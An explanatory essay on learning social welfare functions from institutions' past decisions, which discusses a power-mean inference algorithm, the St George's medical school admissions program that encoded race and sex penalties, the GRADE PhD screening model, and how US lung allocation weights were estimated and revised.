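These results are more useful for showing how data requirements grow than for forecasting how much data a real project would need. For 18 people with unknown weights, the theorem on pairwise choices guarantees an error rate within ten percentage points of the best power mean's only after roughly 300 million comparisons, or about four million if the weights are known. A city council or a health department makes far fewer policy decisions than that, but the theorem covers the worst case, and in the experiments the algorithm learned from a few thousand comparisons.

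The theorem covers only how well the algorithm predicts further choices of the same kind as those in the record, and two quite different combinations of p and weights may predict those equally well. It does not guarantee accurate predictions for other kinds of decision, although Pardeshi and colleagues hope the method could help to imitate a successful policy maker in other domains.

### Policy makers who make mistakes

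Officials sometimes choose the option that is worse by their own standards, and Pardeshi and colleagues model this in two ways. The simpler model assumes that each recorded choice has the same probability ρ of being wrong. The number of examples needed is then proportional to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². If a quarter of the choices are wrong, the algorithm needs about four times as many examples as it would with no errors, and if 40 per cent are wrong, it needs 25 times as many.

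The other model assumes that mistakes are more common when the options are close. The probability of preferring option u to option v is

P(u over v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ·(log M(u) − log M(v))))

This is the formula that AI developers use for pooled ratings, with the logarithm of welfare as the score. The number τ measures how reliably the policy maker picks the better option, and the algorithm estimates it along with p and the weights. The table shows what the five values of τ in the main experiment mean in practice.

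| τ | Chance of picking an option that is 10 per cent better | Chance of picking one that is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 97.8% | almost 100% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Both models treat mistakes as random, so the mistakes average out over many decisions. A bias that pushes every decision in the same direction would instead end up in the weights the algorithm learns.

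### Searching for p and the weights

A preference can switch back and forth as p rises, so an algorithm that improves p in small steps may stop at a wrong value that looks better than those next to it. Pardeshi and colleagues therefore try all 71 values of p from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1.

For each value of p, the computer looks for the best weights by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting them a little in the direction that most reduces the error. Fixing p makes this much easier, because the utilities raised to the power p are then known numbers and each choice only requires one weighted sum to be larger than another. With 18 people, the search is run from 19 starting points, one with equal weights and one for each person with nearly all the weight on that person. The computer keeps the combination of p and weights with the smallest error. Trying all 71 values of p takes about half an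 hour on one graphics processor.

Pardeshi and colleagues have no proof that their algorithm finds the best answer, though it did well in their tests. They also say that using a separate weight for each of 100 million people could require an impractical amount of computation. An analyst studying national policy would probably have to sort people into groups, as the tax economists did, and could then detect favouritism only between those groups.

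### The food donation experiment

To test the algorithm, Pardeshi and colleagues took realistic utilities for many options from an earlier project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019). Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. Shops and canteens call it when they have surplus food, a dispatcher chooses a shelter, pantry or other organisation to receive it, and volunteers drive it there. Sending the food to the nearest organisation saves the volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food may then not reach the people who need it most.

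Lee and colleagues recruited donors, volunteers, and staff from both the recipient organisations and the nonprofit. In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in eight respects, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. The researchers used the answers to fit a scoring function for each participant. WeBuildAI itself uses these functions to rank the possible recipients of each donation, then combines the rankings by Borda count.

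Pardeshi and colleagues used the scoring functions of 18 stakeholders. Each possible action is a donation to one of several hundred organisations, and its utilities are the 18 scores for that organisation. They combined these scores with a power mean instead of the vote that WeBuildAI uses.

They then simulated the policy maker by picking a value of p and a random set of weights. They used these to calculate the welfare from each action, added noise, and gave the results to the algorithm to see whether it could recover p and the weights.

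For the first task they set p to 2.72 and tried five levels of noise in the scores, from none up to a standard deviation of one sixth of the gap between the highest and lowest utilities. With 50 to 800 examples, the learned function predicted new scores almost as well as the true one. The estimates of p and of the weights came closer to the true values as the noise fell and the number of examples rose. (A p of 2.72 is an odd choice for a policy maker, since it means preferring inequality. It values the option (3, 0.2) at 2.33, well above the ordinary average of 1.6.)

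For pairwise choices they set p to −1.62, used 500 to 8,000 examples, and compared each with ten others. Accuracy on noise-free choices improved with more examples and with a more reliable policy maker. Even with τ at 0.1 or 1, where the invented policy maker's choices are nearly random unless the options are far apart, the algorithm predicted the policy maker's true preferences considerably better than it predicted the noisy choices. Its estimates of p varied more than in the first task. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing p has less effect on the fit when p is negative, and the estimates were indeed more consistent when they repeated the test with p set to 1.62. If they are right, the algorithm is least precise about policy makers who care strongly about the worst-off, whose attitude to inequality a developer would probably most want to get right.

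A further test used wholly artificial utilities for 5 to 50 people, and on average only 71.4 per cent of the training choices were correct. With known weights, the algorithm's average accuracy on noise-free choices was still above 93 per cent for every group size. With unknown weights, it did worse as the number of people grew, at about the rate the theory predicts.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm can recover a power mean from choices that a power mean produced, but the test included no real institution's decisions, so it is no evidence that institutions choose this way. There is reason to doubt that dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue did. Lee and colleagues report that a fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations, because dispatchers often chose for convenience. If an analyst fitted a power mean to the dispatchers' choices, the weights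 would probably be high on stakeholders who care about short drives, and the analyst might conclude that the nonprofit valued those people's opinions most.

A more demanding test would compare weights inferred from the dispatchers' choices with weights that people endorse. The comparison could use data from the WeBuildAI project, whose participants also stated how much say each group should have. On average, they gave 46 per cent to the nonprofit's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors.

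The utilities in the experiment also differ from wellbeing. A volunteer's score for a food pantry measures how strongly the volunteer, who won't eat the food, thinks the pantry should get it. A very low p would therefore protect the stakeholder who most disliked a decision, who may have no connection with the hungriest family. On Baum's question of standing, the experiment left out the people with the most at stake, the families themselves. Lee and colleagues had the staff of recipient organisations speak for them, partly because the nonprofit had no contact details for clients and partly because clients generally knew nothing about how the service worked.

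Scores of this kind have no natural zero either. A participant's answers determine only the differences between scores, so someone has to choose where the scale starts, and that choice affects p. Adding 10 to every utility in the earlier example turns the options into (13, 10.2) and (11, 11). If a policy maker with equal weights picks the second option, p must now be below about −6.9, instead of below 0.285 as before. The new figure is outside the range the algorithm searches. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that utility estimates are never completely accurate and leave the problem to future work, though the PROGRESA results show how much can depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

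### Whether a restricted family is a safeguard

Pardeshi and colleagues concede that imitating a policy maker raises ethical questions if the model is misspecified, meaning that the policy maker's real rule is outside the family of functions the algorithm considers. They add that restricting this family to power mean functions "mitigates this risk", because the family comes from natural axioms.

Because the algorithm's weights can't be negative, the rule it learns will never choose a plan that leaves everybody worse off than another plan would. The inversion of Dutch taxes, which had no such restriction, put a negative weight on top earners. The learned rule is also easy to inspect because it has few parameters. If it gives one district three times the weight of another, anyone can see that, whereas the same disparity would be much harder to find in a large neural network trained on the same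 decisions.

However, the family includes many rules that nobody should want an AI system to follow. It allows a weight of zero on an entire ethnic group, or a policy maker who cares only about the best-off. The symmetry axiom, which Pardeshi and colleagues mention, would exclude a weight of zero on a group, since it requires that swapping two people's utilities make no difference. But symmetry holds only when everyone has the same weight, so an analyst who wants to learn the weights to look for favouritism can't assume it.

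Restricting the family also makes misspecification more likely, since it leaves out more of the rules that a policy maker might be following. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), for example, models triage with an aversion to inequality that grows as people's prospects improve. An official who thinks this way might choose (1, 1) over (3, 0.2) in an ordinary year. In an emergency, when every figure is a tenth as large, the same official might choose (0.3, 0.02) over (0.1, 0.1), because saving as many people as possible has become more urgent than treating them alike.

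No power mean can represent this official's choices, because multiplying every utility by the same number never changes how a power mean ranks the options. With equal weights, the first choice requires p below 0.285 and the second requires p above it. If most of the record comes from ordinary years, the algorithm will settle on a low p and treat the emergency decisions as mistakes. In the next emergency, an AI system using that result would choose the more equal plan, whereas the official would have chosen the one that did more good overall. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the theorems guarantee only that the algorithm approaches the best power mean, however bad that is. This isn't a remote case, since Pardeshi and colleagues use a pandemic as their example.

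A low estimate of τ may give some warning, because τ will be low if the best power mean predicts the official's choices poorly. But a low τ could also mean that the official was careless, so the analyst would have to check whether the wrong predictions have something in common, such as involving decisions made during an emergency. A developer who accepted the noise estimate without checking would treat the official's most carefully considered exceptions as errors.

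### Later work

Research since 2024 has extended the method in several ways, but much of it is about choosing a rule or asking people about one, and less is about inferring a rule from an institution's past decisions. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes how their group, which includes two of the researchers behind the 2024 paper, now applies power means to training language models. The power mean combines several objectives for a model's answers. If raters can choose which objective to judge the answers on, their choices can reveal how much weight each objective should have.

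Shapira and colleagues also describe an approach for cases where nobody can settle on one rule. An algorithm builds a small portfolio of policies so that, for any rule in a wide range, at least one policy is close to the best. This could help when past decisions only narrow p down to a range. People could then choose among a few policies after seeing what each does, and the developer wouldn't have to pick a value of p that the evidence doesn't support.

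Other algorithms learn a voting rule instead of a welfare function. *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) calculates how many examples an algorithm needs to learn a rule that selects several winners, such as a committee. It also covers learning an axiom from examples. Someone has to supply the right winners for each set of votes, so this is mainly a way for a designer to specify a rule by example.

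*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) drops the restriction to a family, in a model with two objectives, one of which is the assigned task. For each type of situation, the system counts how often experience favoured the task and moves its estimate towards that proportion. If it starts with the equivalent of one case on each side and experience then favours the task in eight cases out of ten, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. The system could learn one trade-off for emergencies and another for ordinary years, which a power mean can't do. But it would need experience of each type of situation, whereas a fitted power mean can be applied to new utilities. A public institution makes few decisions in any one kind of emergency, so the count would often be too small to give a reliable estimate.

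In most of the remaining work, the designer sets the rule. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) learns each stakeholder's priorities from that person's answers, then averages them, which amounts to choosing p = 1 with equal weights. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) lists several ways for a group to reach a shared ranking rule, including a simulated vote among models of its members, and studies one chosen to give each part of the group proportional influence.

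In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a welfare function from the same family to decide whose opinions an AI developer should spend money on collecting. The developer chooses both the weights and the curvature, which corresponds to p. They prove that if the curvature is negative enough, and one allocation is uniquely best for the worst-off person, that allocation maximises welfare whatever the weights are. The past choices of a policy maker who cared almost entirely about the worst-off would therefore contain hardly any information about whom that policy maker favoured, and an algorithm could not use them to estimate the weights precisely.

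Even well-estimated weights can have more than one meaning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies groups whose members act as if they jointly maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, which is the power mean at p = 1. It interprets the weights as each member's bargaining power or relative importance. The mathematics is the same for both, but they are very different things for a developer, as the Dutch parties and American tariffs showed.

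*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) proposes inferring which social welfare function a machine-learning system is in effect maximising. The question applies to any system that makes predictions for use in decisions, because such a system advances some people's interests over others', whether or not its designers thought about welfare. To answer it, an analyst has to know what would have happened to people under different decisions, but hospitals, banks and schools seldom record what became of the people they turned away.

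## A medical school that automated its past admissions decisions

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on an invented policy maker, but a real institution had already automated its own decisions. By 1982, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had a program that copied how its staff chose applicants for interview. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's law against racial discrimination, found that the school had broken that law. The program had worked as its designer intended, making nearly the same decisions as the staff.

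### How the program chose applicants

St George's had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. Its selectors read the written applications and invited about a quarter of the applicants to interview, and roughly 70 per cent of interviewees received an offer. The school therefore rejected about ten times as many people on paper as after an interview.

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and himself a selector, began writing the program in the 1970s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and wrote rules to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would treat applicants more consistently than a group of people could. In 1979 the computer and the selectors both graded that year's applicants. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that Franglen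 had adjusted the program until its grades had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selectors'. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program classified applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surnames and places of birth. The Commission found that a non-European name could carry a 15-point penalty and that being a woman carried a penalty of 3 points on average. IEEE Spectrum describes these penalties as deductions, but lower scores were apparently better. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking an administrator to enter the same applicant first as a white man, who scored 19 and would get an interview, and then as a non-white woman, who scored 37 and would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

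As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. That is 3 per cent of applicants, but it equals nearly one in eight of the school's roughly 500 interviews. If 70 per cent of the 60 had gone on to receive offers, as other interviewees did, about 40 more people a year would have received an offer without the discrimination.

### How the bias came to light

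Several people at the school saw the rules before anyone outside did. Collier, then a senior lecturer, writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When internal reviewers later questioned the use of names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, complained that the program discriminated. His manager told him to keep the matter confidential so that Collier, who had worked on discrimination for years, would not hear of it.

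Collier found out in November 1986, when he passed an open door and saw Evans entering applications. He and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission, which concluded in February 1988 that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds.

Collier tested the program by changing an applicant's sex and race and leaving everything else the same. Nobody can do this with a committee, because its members remember the file and can give other reasons for their decision. Researchers had already found that British applicants with non-European surnames were less likely to get into medical school, but any one school could answer that its rejected applicants were weaker in ways the statistics didn't capture. St George's could not say this, because the penalties were in its own code. PROGRESA's analysts had to rely on assumptions to separate favouritism from greater benefit,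 but nobody had to do that at St George's.

Although this school left proof of its discrimination, it may not have been the worst offender. Lowry and Macpherson point out that 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. The figures aren't enough to tell which school discriminated more, because nobody knew how many applicants with non-European names each had. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form. It also recommended that staff who select with a program find out what it contains, and that no one person be solely responsible for any stage of selection.

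St George's cooperated with the inquiry and tried to contact people it might have wronged. It offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The Commission decided not to serve the school with a formal non-discrimination notice.

### Agreement with past decisions as a test

Franglen judged the program by how closely it matched the selectors. Suppose the selectors had 500 interviews to give to 2,000 applicants, and they turned down 60 people because of sex or race and invited 60 others instead. A program that ignored sex and race but otherwise copied their judgement would disagree with them about 120 applicants and agree about the other 94 per cent. A program that also copied the discrimination would agree with them about all 2,000. Anyone who tuned the program for agreement would have added the penalties, because they raised its score.

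The school could not have learned from a high score which of these programs it had. If the 90 to 95 per cent is a rate of agreement, as IEEE Spectrum treats it, the fair program would have passed too. The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected every applicant would have agreed with the selectors about three quarters of the time.

Franglen's attempt to make selection consistent probably made things worse for some applicants. Selectors presumably differed in how prejudiced they were, so an applicant with a Nigerian or Pakistani name had some chance of being assessed by a fair one, whereas the program penalized every such applicant.

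The methods in the earlier cases also estimate the weights that best reproduce past decisions. That is the right aim for an economist who wants to describe an institution, because an accurate description of a biased institution includes the bias. But a developer is mistaken to treat a close match as evidence that a system makes good decisions. Checking that requires information from outside the decisions, such as how students fared later.

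### GRADE at the University of Texas

From 2013 to 2019, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a program trained on its own past decisions to predict whether the admissions committee would accept each PhD applicant. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), who describe the program in *GRADE*, trained it on 1,467 applications from the previous four years. GRADE is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of an application and converts the total into a probability. The training procedure penalised large weights, and only 58 of the 427 features kept a nonzero weight.

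The features covered grades, test scores, research area, preferred adviser, the words in recommendation letters, the universities an applicant had attended, and how often the committee had admitted people from the same university before. Waters and Miikkulainen left out publications, awards, the applicant's undergraduate subject and the reputations of the letter writers because they had no reliable way to extract them from the files. They left out the statement of purpose because it did not improve the predictions. So if the committee had tended to overlook what applicants wrote about themselves, GRADE would do the same, and measuring its agreement with the committee would not show that anything had been lost.

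In 2013 GRADE sorted 588 applicants into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. Committee members had to review only the middle group in full. For the others they checked the score and looked for information the program didn't have, such as publications, which took about a fifth as long as a full review. Waters and Miikkulainen estimated that the whole process took 145 hours instead of 549.

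GRADE predicted 87.1 per cent of that year's decisions correctly, or about 512 of 588. Predicting rejection for every applicant would have been correct 496 times. Waters and Miikkulainen acknowledge that the accuracy figure means little alone, and stress that GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no errors. But they counted an error whenever GRADE disagreed with the committee, whose members could see GRADE's scores that year. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that knowing a low score would inevitably bias how a reader saw the file. If he is right, some of the agreement came from reviewers following GRADE, and any later version trained on those decisions would have learned partly from GRADE's earlier scores.

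The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 and announced this that December, while GRADE's designers were giving a talk about it to Rolston's department. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) records two explanations. The department said on Twitter that such systems could encode bias, but a spokesperson later said GRADE had become too difficult to maintain. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have checked how scores differed between demographic groups. Without that check, there is no good evidence on whether GRADE disadvantaged any group.

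### Why leaving out race or sex is not enough

Miikkulainen defended GRADE by saying it had no bias that he and Waters could measure. In a separate experiment, they had given the model each applicant's gender and ethnicity, and it put zero weight on both. They concluded in 2013 that the department's decisions were based on academic merit.

This inference can fail because other features, called *proxies*, can carry the same information. At St George's, surname and birthplace were proxies for race, which was not on the form. The Independent reported research from St Mary's Hospital Medical School in London in which a European surname predicted a medical school place better than ethnic origin did. This makes sense if selectors were reacting to the names they saw.

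Franglen's program used explicit proxies, but a statistical model can pick up proxies without anyone intending it. In an invented example, 200 applicants have equally good grades. Selectors interview 20 per cent of the 90 who belong to a minority and 40 per cent of the 110 who don't. School S has 80 of the minority applicants and 20 of the others, and school T has the remaining 10 and 90. The selectors therefore interview 24 of the 100 applicants from S and 38 of the 100 from T. A model given each applicant's school but not their minority status will learn to predict a 24 per cent chance of an interview for applicants from S and 38 per cent for those from T.

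| Who gets the 62 interviews | Minority applicants interviewed | Other applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| The selectors' choices | 20% | 40% |
| A lottery using the model's predicted chances | 26% | 35% |
| The applicants with the highest predicted chances | 7% | 51% |

Hiding minority status halves the gap if interviews are assigned by lottery. But admissions offices invite the applicants with the best scores, so all 62 interviews go to applicants from T, and the gap more than doubles, from 20 percentage points to 44. The 20 majority applicants from S also get no interviews, although the selectors had no prejudice against them. Judged by agreement with the selectors, this is still better than the lottery, because it matches their decisions for about 62 per cent of applicants instead of 58.

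GRADE's zero weight on ethnicity means that ethnicity did not improve the predictions enough to be worth including once the model had the other features. A direct penalty as large as the one at St George's would probably have shown up in that weight. Critics suggested to Inside Higher Ed that there could also have been a reluctance to admit graduates of historically Black universities or women's colleges. That might not have shown up, because the feature for past admissions from each university would already have accounted for it. Critics also pointed out that recommendation letters, whose words GRADE scored, tend to describe women and men differently.

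Some proxies also measure something a university has reason to care about. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates an admissions system in which past injustice has lowered one group's actual skills as well as its scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. The gaps between groups are proportional to the size of this historical effect. Forcing equal acceptance rates makes the predictions less accurate, and the loss of accuracy grows with the historical effect. A developer can delete surnames without losing much useful information, but deleting test scores would discard real information about applicants along with the effects of the injustice.

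### Inherited gaps in recent models

*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) examined what a model learns from a hospital's decisions when it is trained to predict which children will be admitted from emergency care. Using only information from the start of the visit, the model had an AUROC of 0.921, which means that it gives a randomly chosen admitted child a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was sent home about 92 per cent of the time. With information from the end of the visit, the figure was 97 per cent.

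By Franglen's standard, this is an excellent model. The researchers then used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it, to compare how each input affected predictions for children of different races. The model's most important input was the triage score, which rates how urgent each case is. A non-urgent score lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children than for white children, while an emergency score raised it more for white children. The researchers concluded that models trained on biased data will apply that bias to future patients.

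This is good evidence that the model's use of the triage score differed by race, but weaker evidence that it was unfair, because children with the same triage score may differ medically. SHAP values also can't establish whether the model enlarged the hospital's disparities. That would require comparing the gap in the model's recommendations with the gap in the doctors' decisions, as in the table above.

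A field experiment in selective college admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found less cause for concern. It compared two models that scored applicants in deciles, from the lowest tenth to the highest. On average, one model's scores were 0.48 deciles higher than the other's for applicants from underrepresented minorities and 0.51 deciles higher for applicants who were the first in their families to attend college. For every group, the estimated effect of showing the more favourable score on an applicant's chance of admission was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

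This result counts somewhat against Rolston's worry that a score inevitably influences a reader's judgement, although differences of half a decile may be too small to notice. Comparing two models also can't reveal a bias they share. The result depends on people making the final decision, whereas at St George's the computer did all the initial selection, so applicants it rejected never reached a human reader who might have disagreed.

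## Organ allocation rules whose old weights were measured and then revised

When a deceased donor's lungs become available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them, and offers go down the list until a patient's doctors accept. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules under federal oversight. Its old lung rule, like the program at St George's, applied one fixed procedure to everyone. But before replacing the rule in 2023, the OPTN had analysts estimate the weights it implied, and then compared those weights with what people said they wanted.

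### From 36 categories to one score

The old rule sorted the candidates for an adult donor's lungs into 36 ordered categories, based on the distance between the donor's and candidate's hospitals, the candidate's age and the blood type match. Within most categories it ranked them by the Lung Allocation Score (LAS), which runs from 0 to 100. The LAS combined a candidate's expected survival over the next year with and without a transplant, and gave survival without one twice the weight. No score could move a candidate ahead of anyone in a higher category, so a candidate with an LAS of 90 whose hospital was 251 nautical miles from the donor ranked behind one with an LAS of 30 at 249 miles.

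The new system, called continuous distribution, gives each candidate points for every relevant characteristic and ranks candidates by the total. Adding the points together requires a numerical weight for each characteristic, so the OPTN's lung committee had to decide how much distance matters compared with urgency, which a list of categories can leave unspecified.

### What the old rule implied

Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, took 6,466 rankings that the computer had produced for adult donors in 2018, with an average of 402 candidates each. They fitted a ranked logit, the model that Björkegren and colleagues used for PROGRESA, and got this priority score:

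V = 0.040·LAS − 0.007·distance + 1.008·match − 1.601·child

Distance is in nautical miles. The match term is 1 if the candidate has the donor's blood type and −1 otherwise, and the child term is 1 for candidates under 12. Under these coefficients, 25 more LAS points counted as much as being 143 nautical miles closer.

To compare the importance of the characteristics, Stewart and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the range of that characteristic's values in the data. Distance, which ran up to 4,415 miles, could change the score by 30.9, medical priority (LAS) by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. The OPTN went on to use these figures as shares of the total, which are 81 per cent for distance, 10 for medical priority, 5 for blood type and 4 for age. The 81 per cent depends heavily on the most remote hospitals. If the longest distance had been 1,000 miles, the same coefficients would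 have given distance 48 per cent, while the exchange rates would not have changed.

The fitted weights are also limited because the old rule had no constant exchange rate between LAS and distance. Distance did not affect ranking within a zone but outweighed everything else between zones, and the coefficient of 0.007 blends the two. The fitted score ranks a candidate with an LAS of 90 at 251 miles above one with an LAS of 50 at 200 miles, while the old rule ranked them the other way around. On average, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so they disagreed about roughly one pair of candidates in ten.

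The age term shows why such coefficients shouldn't be read as attitudes to people. Children under 12 lost 1.6 points when the donor was an adult but gained 1.9 when the donor was under 18. The loss is more likely to have arisen because adult lungs seldom fit young children than because the OPTN cared less about them, but an analyst with only the adult donors' lists might conclude otherwise. Stewart and colleagues cautioned that the weights might not be the ones policymakers had intended, even though in this case the analysts knew the rule exactly.

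### The values exercise and the simulations

The OPTN also asked people to compare the possible priorities two at a time, using the analytic hierarchy process, which converts such comparisons into percentage weights. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the paper on which the OPTN's board based its decision, reports that 196 people took part, including patients, professionals and members of the public.

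| Priority | Implied by the old rule (adult donors) | Values exercise | Adopted for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 10% for both kinds of survival | About 25% | 25% |
| Survival after a transplant | (included above) | About 25% | 25% |
| Biological disadvantage | 5% (blood type match only) | Unclear | 15% |
| Being a child | 4% (against under-12s) | 20% | 20% |
| Having once donated an organ | None | About 12% | 5% |
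| Distance | 81% | 10% | 10% |

Biological disadvantage covers blood type, height and antibodies that rule out many donors, each weighted at 5 per cent. Miller and Alcorn write in one place that participants gave biological disadvantage about 40 per cent of the weight, but the figures they report for the other priorities leave only about 8 per cent for it.

The third source of evidence was a simulation of ten sets of weights, run in two rounds by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the national transplant data. In the second round, simulated deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 under the old rule to between 231 and 280 under the new weights. With distance weighted at 10 per cent, there were 260 deaths when survival without a transplant and survival after one had equal weight, and 231 when survival without a transplant had double weight, as in the LAS. The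 committee still chose equal weights because they gave the best combined survival before and after transplant, and because most participants in the exercise thought the two equally important. The median distance lungs travelled rose from 195 to 353 miles, though slightly fewer lungs needed a flight.

The stated values prevailed almost completely over the implied ones on distance, the main disagreement. The committee overruled participants on former organ donors, who very rarely need lungs. It used simulations to check that the preferred weights would not have bad results, and to see where more weight would stop helping. In these simulations, children's transplant rates hardly improved once the weight given to children went above 20 per cent. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024) is an account by the team that analysed these trade-offs, from the Massachusetts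 Institute of Technology (MIT) and the network's contractor. It gives the team's work more of the credit, and reports that the committee selected weights the team had highlighted.

The revealed preference analysis was useful mainly for measuring how far the old rule was from what people said they wanted, much as a value audit does. The exercise is weaker evidence of what the public wants, because its participants were volunteers whom the OPTN had reached largely through transplant organisations. Staff of the organisations that recover organs, who have to arrange the transport, rated efficiency higher than others did.

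### Two candidates

Suppose Ann and Ben are adults with the same blood type, height and antibodies, and neither has donated an organ. Without a transplant, Ann can expect to live 300 days of the next year and Ben 180. With a transplant, Ann can expect to live 1,450 days of the next five years and Ben 1,400. Ann's hospital is 40 miles from the donor, and Ben's is 600 miles away.

The points for urgency are

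25 · (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

where d is the expected number of days without a transplant. The curve is steep at the urgent end, so losing a day adds more points for someone with a week left than for someone with most of a year. Points for survival after transplant rise in a straight line, reaching 25 for the full five years.

| 2023 weights | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Survival after transplant | 19.9 | 19.2 |
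| Distance | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| Total, leaving out points they share | 30.6 | 31.5 |

Ben goes first because his urgency outweighs both the distance and his slightly shorter expected survival. Under the old rule, Ann would have gone first no matter how ill Ben was, because her hospital was in the nearest zone.

### The mistake about blood type O

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023, and the transplant rate rose by 16 per cent over the following year (OPTN, 2024). The supply of donors changes from year to year, so the new score may not have caused the whole increase. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), also reports higher transplant rates and fewer waiting-list deaths in early studies.

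Transplants for candidates with blood type O, who make up about half of those waiting, fell from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after it, while transplants for every other blood type rose (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*). The simulations had predicted an improvement for type O candidates, but they had let these candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type, when they can accept only type O lungs.

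The published weight for blood type, 5 per cent, was also misleading. The committee had used a curve that gave the full 5 points only to someone whom no donor would match. Type O candidates, who match about half of donors, got 0.455 points. The old rule had probably protected them better, because it offered type O lungs to type O candidates before anyone else aged 12 or over in the same zone.

On 27 September 2023 the OPTN raised the points for type O to 5 and left the weight on blood type at 5 per cent. The transplant rate for type O candidates then rose by 29 per cent (interval 13 to 47) but remained the lowest of any blood type. Lyden and colleagues estimate that if the OPTN had used the new points from the start, type O candidates would have received about 58 more transplants and type A candidates about 49 fewer, with the same total number of deaths.

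The OPTN committee had meant to compensate for the disadvantage of having type O blood, but it relied on a faulty forecast. An algorithm that learned from the rankings of spring 2023 would therefore have concluded that the OPTN cared very little about that disadvantage. The published weights would not have revealed the mistake either, since they were the same before and after the correction.

### More weight on distance in 2026

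In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the OPTN reported that more lungs were going to patients out of order because the organisations placing them were skipping candidates on the list. The rise coincided with the new score. On 20 November the OPTN's board used its emergency powers to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 per cent and reduce all the others in proportion. It hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the list easier to follow. The board's summary, OPTN (2025), acknowledges that a tight schedule limited the modelling and that weights above 15 per cent were associated with rising deaths on the waiting list.

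The change took effect on 7 May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) also sets out a new distance scale, which is steep between 400 and 1,000 miles. Ann now gets 34.3 points and Ben 31.9, so the lungs go to Ann. Under the 2023 weights, Ben would have gone first if he were expected to live fewer than about 200 days without a transplant. That threshold is now about 136 days.

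The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, in ISHLT (2026), strongly opposes the change. It points out that out-of-order allocation of lungs had already fallen back to its earlier level by the time of the vote, and that the lung committee had voted unanimously to leave the weight unchanged for now. It also objects that the board acted before analysts had finished the modelling that the committee requested. Public comment closed on 3 July 2026, when the new weights were already in force. They expire after twelve months unless the board adopts them permanently.

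The board gave nearness more weight relative to urgency largely to get people to obey the list. An analyst who inferred values from the 2026 rankings would wrongly conclude that nearness had become more valuable. Training a system on who actually received lungs, instead of on the rankings, would add another error, because the system would also learn from cases in which someone ignored the rule.

### Kidneys and a formula that included race

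In the kidney case, the fault was in the measurements used to rank patients. Waiting time counts heavily in kidney allocation. An adult starts to accumulate it when dialysis begins, or earlier if estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres of blood filtered per minute or below. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and many used a formula that included race. According to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, the formula gave Black patients values about 16 to 18 per cent higher than other patients with the same results.

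Black patients' kidney function was recorded as 16 per cent higher than the same results would have meant for anyone else, so a Black patient whose value would otherwise have been 18 got about 21 and did not qualify. Their kidney function had to fall to 17.2 on the scale used for everyone else before the recorded value reached the qualifying level of 20. If it was falling by 2 a year, the extra wait was about 1.4 years.

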